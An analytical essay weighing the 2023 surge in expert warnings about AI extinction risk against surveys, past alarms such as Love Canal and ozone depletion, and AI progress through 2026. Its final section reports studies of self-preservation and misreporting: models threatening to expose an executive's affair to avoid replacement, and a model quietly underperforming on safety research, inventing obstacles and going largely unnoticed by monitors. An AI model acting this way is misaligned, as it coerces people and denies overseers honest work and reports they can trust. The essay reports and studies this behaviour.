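A sudden rise in endorsements can happen without anyone changing their mind. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view you don't hold, or hiding one you do, because of social pressure. He developed the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, and applied it to the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. Many people had privately opposed their communist governments for years, and those governments fell quickly once enough opponents saw that they weren't alone.

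Ten researchers could all privately put the risk from AI at 10% but differ in how many others must say so before they will. If the first speaks regardless, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, all ten could speak within weeks. To a journalist, it would look as if many researchers had changed their minds. But if the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two people to speak, only the first would ever speak. The private beliefs are the same in both cases, so public statements can be a very bad guide to them.

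If signers were disclosing concerns they already held, that would explain why the median in the anonymous AI Impacts surveys stayed at 5% through the surge. AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament also gave extinction a probability in the low single digits. The extinction statement opened with a little over 350 signers, some of whom weren't AI researchers. Enough researchers were already worried before the surge to supply most of those signatures. In the summer of 2022, about 270 AI Impacts respondents (48%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and they came from a partial sample of authors at only two conferences.

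The surveys can't show that fear had kept these people quiet, but there is some evidence of pressure. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's statement says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, though its organisers had an incentive to say so. A remark by LeCun, recorded in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, is more telling. After Bengio had signed the pause letter, LeCun said he thought that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". If LeCun could be unsure of the views of two colleagues he had shared a Turing Award with, less connected researchers could hardly have known what others in their field thought.

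Disclosure of privately held views explains the famous endorsements less well. Hinton and Bengio both describe new beliefs, and Hinton hid his for a few months at most. Russell and Schneier had already published their views. Disclosure better explains the several hundred less prominent endorsers, but their earlier views are the hardest to find.

Once worry about extinction had become respectable, social pressure may also have reversed, giving sceptics with worried colleagues reasons to keep quiet. Public statements would then have exaggerated private concern.

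### Why experts disagree

Some experts' lack of concern about AI risk would count for less if they had never encountered the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew several AI safety ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

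The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group wanted artificial general intelligence sooner than the second did.

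Many of the experts didn't know the safety literature. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew the concepts better were more concerned. Of the participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

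Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and can be expected to worry about the risks, and they could account for a good part of the correlation.

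In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave participants one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* and, as a control, a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Still, the experiment gave no evidence that sceptics change their minds as soon as they encounter the argument. About half of the sample (51%) already agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, so some people evidently knew the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. LeCun, a leading sceptic, had debated instrumental convergence with Russell in detail, so ignorance of the argument can't explain his scepticism.

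The clusters also suggest that ρ is well above zero. People who learn about AI risk from the same few writers will know more but will also share any mistakes those writers made. Experts who have never read those writers may share the mistakes of their own field.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The results suggest that people can easily misread a headline figure from such a sample. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both, much like Schneier.

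### Selection and incentives

Both sides had something to gain. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that the company leaders who signed were also proposing regulations that would strengthen their own position. They added that if those leaders believed their systems might soon kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. If a chief executive would benefit from signing whether or not the danger is real, their signature is little evidence that it is.

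Critics had incentives too. LeCun led AI research at Meta, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, was a vice president at Google. But employers didn't dictate opinions, since the head of Google DeepMind signed the statement. Agüera y Arcas's three co-writers belonged to Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, and disagreed with him in public, which makes simple local conformity a less likely explanation, at least at Mila.

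Statements that go against the speaker's own interests or wishes deserve more weight. Bengio had built his career on bringing AI closer to human intelligence, and he describes the pain of thinking that such work could be destructive. He also writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. Hinton was warning about a technology he had helped to create, and he was an investor in Radical Ventures, the AI investment firm that published Brindle's interview. But Hinton was 75 and ready to retire anyway, and both men received enormous attention for speaking out. Bengio warned that people with strong positions on either side, himself included, should look for the biases behind their certainty.

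Selection is harder to correct for. The names of those who declined are missing, and the people whose reasons are on record are unusual. A Turing Award winner is more likely than the three-hundredth signer to have ideas of his own and to have a journalist ask about them. To find out how independent the rest were, a researcher could privately ask a random sample of signers, and of comparable people who declined, when they first held their view, what changed it and whose names they had seen before deciding. She could then check their answers against old emails, talks and papers.

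## Comparing with earlier alarms whose outcome is known

An outsider who can't check the signers' reasons can still look at how similar alarms turned out. The more often alarms that spread as cascades have proved false, the more she should doubt this one at the outset. But nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often that happens, and most lists of past alarms come from people who wanted to show either that the public panics or that officials ignore warnings.

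Kuran and Sunstein chose Love Canal, Alar and TWA Flight 800 as examples of mistaken alarm. They wrote in 1999, so we can check their verdicts against later evidence.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the school board for a dollar, and a school and houses were built. In the mid-1970s, heavy rain brought some of the chemicals to the surface. Residents led by Lois Gibbs demanded to be moved, and the authorities relocated 239 families in 1978 and about 700 more from 1980. The publicity helped pass the Superfund law on cleaning up waste sites, and Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund by 1994.

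Kuran and Sunstein thought it was unproven that the contamination, "assuming it occurred, ever posed a significant risk to anyone". They also wrote that state follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends, but their footnote cites an American Council on Science and Health report on "unfounded health scares" rather than the studies themselves.

The contamination did occur. State and federal staff took more than 800 air samples from 400 houses, and the levels of two chemicals were highest in the homes nearest the landfill, according to *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008). Gensburg and colleagues traced 6,181 former residents through 1996 for the state health department and counted 725 deaths. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) reports 304 cancers among the 5,052 people they could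 follow. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the same rate as among people of the same age and sex in New York State outside New York City.

| Outcome, 1979–1996 | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury and poisoning | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
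| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

The excess of heart attacks disappears in a comparison with the surrounding county, so it probably reflects something about the region. The excess of fatal injuries, which include suicides and car accidents, remains. Gensburg and colleagues couldn't rule out psychological stress or effects of the chemicals on the nervous system as causes. If stress is the explanation, the alarm itself may have caused some of the harm.

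The cancer figures make a rise of more than about 5% in cancer overall unlikely. They don't rule out a large rise in a rare type, and half the residents were 30 or younger when the follow-up began. Other researchers had linked bladder and kidney cancer to similar chemicals, so the ratios for those two cancers deserve some attention even though their intervals include 1.

The results for births are the hardest to reconcile with Kuran and Sunstein's verdict. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) examined 1,799 births to women from the neighbourhood and found a statistically significant excess of premature births in the years before the families moved away.

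People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* reports that residents "are not especially prone to early mortality, cancer, or birth defects". *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* (Scott, 2008) reports that Gibbs accused health officials of a "final whitewash". The health department had conceded that it could not necessarily link any unusual pattern to the chemicals (Sun Journal, 2004).

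Kuran and Sunstein were right that the most frightening claims made about Love Canal at the time went beyond the evidence. For example, a 1980 study with no control group reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and a better-designed study later found no excess. But they were wrong to doubt the contamination, and the premature births weaken their claim about health trends, though it remains disputed whether the chemicals caused those births. The studies also can't show what would have happened if the families had stayed.

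### Alar

Growers used to spray apples with a chemical called Alar to keep them on the tree longer. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that Alar would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, and the television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the estimate. Parents stopped buying apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. Per million exposed children, the three estimates imply about 238, 9 and 4 cancers. Kuran and Sunstein also report that a United Nations panel thought even the lowest estimate too high and found Alar not dangerous to people.

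The EPA's reassessment was less reassuring. *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993), which uses Alar's chemical name, says the agency opened a special review in July 1984, more than four years before the broadcast, because Alar and its breakdown product UDMH caused tumours in several species. In 1993 the agency classed both as probable human carcinogens based on animal studies. It still allowed Alar on greenhouse flowers, where it estimated the cancer risk to workers at roughly one in a million.

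The manufacturer withdrew Alar from food in 1989. EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) shows that the agency had proposed a ban based partly on a 12-month interim report from a two-year mouse study, so the complaint that officials acted on unfinished evidence has some basis. International experts were less alarmed. Caroldi notes in *Daminozide* that a United Nations panel set an acceptable daily intake that year for Alar containing little UDMH.

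The uproar also prompted a two-month investigation, after which the EPA admitted that growers might have treated up to 15% of the apple crop, not the 4% it had believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*.

If the EPA's last figure is right, the public heard a number about 60 times too high, so Kuran and Sunstein's verdict on the size of the risk holds. The suggestion that Alar posed no danger at all is still disputed. A list that recorded only whether each danger was real might count Alar as a correct alarm without showing how far the risk was overstated. The same could happen with AI if the risk of extinction turned out to be real but far below the figures people gave in 2023.

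### TWA Flight 800

When TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board, rumours of a bomb or missile spread quickly. A White House commission soon proposed new security measures against terrorism, and President Clinton approved most of them. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates of $400 million a year in direct costs to taxpayers and over $6 billion in all. They argue that the measures might cause deaths, because slower and more expensive flights would lead some travellers to drive instead, which is more dangerous. In 1999 the cause of the crash was still unknown, though no evidence pointed to an attack.

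In August 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank of TWA Flight 800, most likely after a short circuit. Kuran and Sunstein were right to doubt that a bomb had caused the crash. But the crash had exposed a real hazard that security checks did nothing to reduce, and regulators did not require airlines to make the vapour in these tanks less flammable until 2008.

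The hijackings of 11 September 2001 later showed that terrorists were a serious threat to American aviation, which makes it harder to call the spending on security a response to an imaginary danger. The hijackings don't vindicate the belief that terrorists had destroyed Flight 800, so whether this alarm was right depends on whether we judge it by that belief or by the broader claim that terrorists threatened aviation.

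### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a much larger comparison, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of authors critical of such scares.

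They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they define as 67–95%, that the risk didn't exist. To assess the evidence, they looked first to international scientific bodies, then to national ones, and to journal articles if neither had reviewed the question. They upheld four cases as false alarms.

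| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Love Canal, acid rain, ozone depletion |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
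| Precaution that could create other risks | 6 | Alar, nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu (1976), saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease |

They conclude that false alarms are rare. Their definition suits a study of regulation but not one of beliefs. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so the parents who feared one were mistaken, yet the case doesn't count as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The critique on Cambridge Network, written by the Scientific Alliance, makes this objection to the definition. (It also says that Hansen and Tickner listed MMR as undecided, which they didn't.)

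The criteria for a real risk have drawn criticism too. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) was a response to an earlier version of the analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that Hansen and his colleagues had called highly uncertain risks real without any demonstrated harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. On this view, some of the 28 should be classed as undecided.

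Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, which could change the result a lot. They count four of the 88 alarms as mistaken, or under 5%. If all the undecided and unregulated alarms were also mistaken, the total would be 47, or 53%, even without moving any cases out of the "real" category, as Cox suggests doing.

Swine flu is the most instructive of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 influenza, and one died. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but the vaccination programme led to some deaths. The experts had expected an epidemic partly because every earlier new strain had come with a major one, but there had been so few strains that this was a weak guide. Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that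 the decision was wrong on the evidence of the time, so this alarm may have been justified even though it was inaccurate.

### How to build a fairer list

All of these collections select cases by how they turned out, or how someone thought they turned out. Kuran and Sunstein selected mistakes, and they admit to using vivid examples to convince readers that vivid examples sway people. For its first volume, in 2001, the European Environment Agency selected warnings that officials had wrongly ignored. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. They also invited industry representatives to submit false alarms, but no suitable examples emerged. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases leave out every alarm that nobody disputed, so even a perfect classification of them couldn't show how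 often alarms in general are right.

People remember past alarms selectively in the same way. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, notes that some risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude", and the same is probably true of past scares. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms were well founded, and people remember 60% of the mistaken ones as scares but only 20% of the well-founded ones, because those turned into ordinary safety rules. They will remember 42 mistaken alarms and 6 well-founded ones, and so will think that one alarm in eight was right, when the true figure is 30%.

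A researcher who wanted a fairer base rate could work like this:

1. Choose the alarms by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every new technological or health danger that made the front page of certain newspapers in certain years.
2. Write down what people claimed at the time, including any probability, size or date.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the outcome judge whether the alarm spread as a cascade, for example by checking whether coverage grew without new evidence.
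4. Have someone else judge the outcome, with "undecided" as a possible answer and an estimate of how far the claim overshot or undershot.
5. Record what precautions people took, and report how much the result changes when the doubtful cases go one way or the other.

The third step is easy to forget. Kuran and Sunstein point out that there is no cascade when millions of people react independently to the same event. A list of everything that frightened the public would therefore not measure how often alarms that spread as cascades were justified.

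### Ozone depletion

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it is freed again after destroying each one.

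Before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. For a while the danger seemed to shrink, as committees of the US National Academy of Sciences lowered their forecast of the eventual loss from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. None of the forecasts had predicted a hole over Antarctica. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, while scientists were still establishing that chlorine was the cause.

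The alarm about ozone loss was right, and for a time experts underestimated the loss. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, and by 2065 it had lost two-thirds of its ozone. With the controls in place, the Antarctic ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations-backed assessment.

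Public fear was a poor guide to which danger was worse. Kuran and Sunstein report that in a 1987 EPA study, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites above the thinning of the ozone layer. Both alarms had spread widely. The ozone alarm rested on a chemical mechanism that other laboratories could check and on measurements that could have refuted it.

### The year 2000 problem and successful precautions

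Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. A year later, it would calculate 0 − 65 = −65. During the 1990s, programmers and consultants warned that errors like this could stop payments, power stations and aircraft. The US Department of Commerce estimated American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, and the consulting firm Gartner estimated $300–600 billion worldwide.

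Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but we can't tell from that alone whether the Y2K repairs had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that the Y2K bug would cause widespread failures if left alone. If she was right and the repairs were thorough, a quiet January had perhaps a 95% chance. If the bug was never serious, a quiet January was certain. Seeing a quiet January should therefore lower her estimate only from 50% to 49%. This is an example of the prevention problem, in which successful precautions make a real danger look imaginary.

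Places that took few precautions are more informative. The economist John Quiggin argued that the problem had been overstated, because countries and organisations that did little about it had no more trouble than those that spent heavily. If an unprepared country had only a 20% chance of a quiet January when the bug was serious, then seeing one there should lower the worried person's credence from 50% to 17%. But unprepared countries used fewer computers and often ran software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. If that raised their chance of a quiet January to 60%, her credence should fall only to 38%.

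She could also look at what the precautions found. Engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of a system and watch whether it failed. If it did, the system had a real fault, whatever happened in January. Some faults escaped repair. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The faults were real, and some could do serious harm, but there is much less evidence that they would have combined into a general collapse, the claim that frightened people most.

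Because of the prevention problem, anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning averted the disaster. That claim is credible only if they can show that the precautions changed something. They can for ozone, because the hole opened before production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell, and instruments then recorded chlorine in the atmosphere levelling off and declining. Yet Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include ozone depletion because a 1994 book had called it a false alarm.

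### What a base rate can say about AI

A good base rate would give an outsider a starting point before she looks at any evidence about AI. Suppose she thinks the chance of an extinction-level outcome is 5% if the 2023 alarm was well founded and 0.1% if it wasn't. If 40% of comparable alarms were well founded, her overall estimate should be about 2%. If only 10% were, it should be about 0.6%. So a poor record for past alarms would lower her estimate, but not to nearly zero.

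However, it's hard to say which earlier alarms are comparable. A good number of fears about chemicals and pollution proved sound, but no prediction of the end of the world has. The 2023 worry about AI belonged in both groups, because it concerned a new technology and predicted total harm. Hansen and Tickner also found few parallels in when and why people came to believe the four false alarms they examined, so there is no reliable way to recognize a false alarm early.

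Most of the earlier alarms were also about harm that people could count while it was still limited, such as tumours in mice or missing ozone. People could find out that they had worried too much or too little while the damage was still bearable. The full harm of human extinction would be visible only when it was too late to correct anything, so the record of ordinary alarms is weak evidence of how well people estimate that kind of risk.

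James Lewis of CSIS dismissed concern about AI as the latest in a series of panics that had all been wrong. Suppose there had been 20 earlier alarms about human extinction, each with a 5% chance of coming true. The chance that none did would still be 36%. With a 1% chance each, it would be 82%. Twenty failed predictions would therefore favour the 1% figure over the 5% figure by only about two to one.

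Even that probably overstates the evidence. If any of those alarms had come true, nobody would be here to count them, so anyone who counts them will find that none did, whether the danger was large or small. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. Near misses and disasters that stopped short of extinction are better evidence, because people survive to record them.

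## Checking the concern against what has happened since

Past alarms offer a rough starting point, but there are now more than three years of evidence about AI itself. The most dramatic news since 2023 concerns what AI can do, and that is only one part of the risk. It helps to split the risk into three factors:

- Capability: how likely is it that very capable AI arrives by a given date?
- Behaviour: if it arrives, how likely is it that the AI acts dangerously, or that someone uses it to do great harm?
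- Safeguards: if that happens, how likely is it that people fail to stop it before the harm becomes permanent?

Suppose, for illustration, that someone in 2023 answered 50%, 20% and 30%. Her risk estimate would have been 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. Each factor needs its own check, because news that changes the first may not change the other two.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The best baseline is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so the 2023 surge can't have influenced its forecasts. According to Hadshar, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Eighty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 89 were experts, including specialists in AI. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and explained their reasoning in writing. The organisers gave prizes for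 good explanations.

Forecasts about the year 2100 cannot be checked yet, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants who accurately predicted one another's forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Months of argument barely narrowed such gaps, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

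The AI experts' median comes from only 29 people, and they were an unusual group. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, just five people, gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did well on this measure mainly because they could predict one another, which may only mean they knew one another's opinions.

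### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned AI performance: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

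| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' expectations by about 65 to 1. But they probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so the real ratio may be closer to the ratio for a single outcome, which is between 2 and 4 to 1.

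The experts' advantage didn't extend to every subject. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress.

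Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy on these short-range questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

### Mathematics

AI researchers made a larger mistake in the autumn of 2023. Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050. It gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal within 22 years.

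In September 2026, OpenAI resolved one of the six remaining Millennium problems. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, which found that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

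Even people who had seen the Navier–Stokes result were surprised. Williams reports that superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted Riemann proof in 2050. On the public prediction site Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That question is stricter because it requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

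A forecast of even odds by 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier date, so a single early success doesn't refute it. Picking out the most surprising of many forecasts also makes the forecasters look worse than they were. The same researchers expected 35 of the 39 tasks in the survey to be feasible within ten years.

Between the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. In 2023 a sceptic could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the surge in concern was a change of mood, since general impressions had shifted far more than forecasts for specific tasks. The mathematics results suggest that at least some of those task forecasts were too late.

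The Riemann proof is unusual evidence about the risk itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to Alpöge's announcement by calling the problem the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof arrived without the outcome Bostrom imagined. This is weak evidence about how an AI like Bostrom's would behave, because his AI had the power to take over the solar system and Claude doesn't. It does show that the first factor can rise a long way without the catastrophe in the thought experiment.

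### How long a task AI can finish

Theorems are an unusual product, so a more general measure is useful. The nonprofit METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone.

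Forecasters have underestimated this too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked people to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already most of the increase the median expert had predicted for the year. The median expert expected a model to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

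People close to the measurements forecast no better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. A model released two and a half months after that one reached about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. METR warns that figures above 16 hours from this set of tasks are unreliable.

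Two reanalyses suggest that the growth in METR's time horizons is real, but that equal steps on the graph don't always mean equal progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

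#### Weaker results on real work

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary jobs. Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees.

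METR's newest results show the same split. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but this is much harder for tasks that need judgement. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development.

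This matters for risk because a takeover of the kind Russell and Hinton feared would presumably require planning, persuasion and judgement in situations where there is no correct answer to check against. But AI research includes a lot of checkable work, and Newsroom America mentions another METR study, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If AI speeds up the research that improves its judgement, today's weakness may not last.

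#### What this does to the first factor

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median date if that happens. Half of 80% gives a rough 40% chance by 2047. The comparison is loose because the people and the definitions differ (the 2026 one leaves out physical work), but there still looks to have been a large upward revision by a group that had been sceptical.

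*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that forecasts based on surveys, markets and computing trends all now predict AGI sooner than they once did. Very few forecasts about AGI have resolved, however, and the forecasters all see the same information, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Even so, people who dismissed the concern in 2023 on the grounds that very capable AI was centuries away had a weaker argument than it seemed.

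### Whether AI behaves dangerously

In their 2019 debate, Russell expected capable systems to resist shutdown as a side effect of almost any goal, while LeCun thought people would have to build such a threat on purpose. Researchers can now test a close version of this disagreement on real models.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 leading models the job of handling email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, although nobody had told them to. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals, and knew of no case like this in real use. The result shows that the behaviour can appear without anyone designing it, but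 it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

A more recent finding comes closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the tasks, some of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring. An open refusal would arguably have been fine in those cases, but it is worrying that the model hid what it was doing and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

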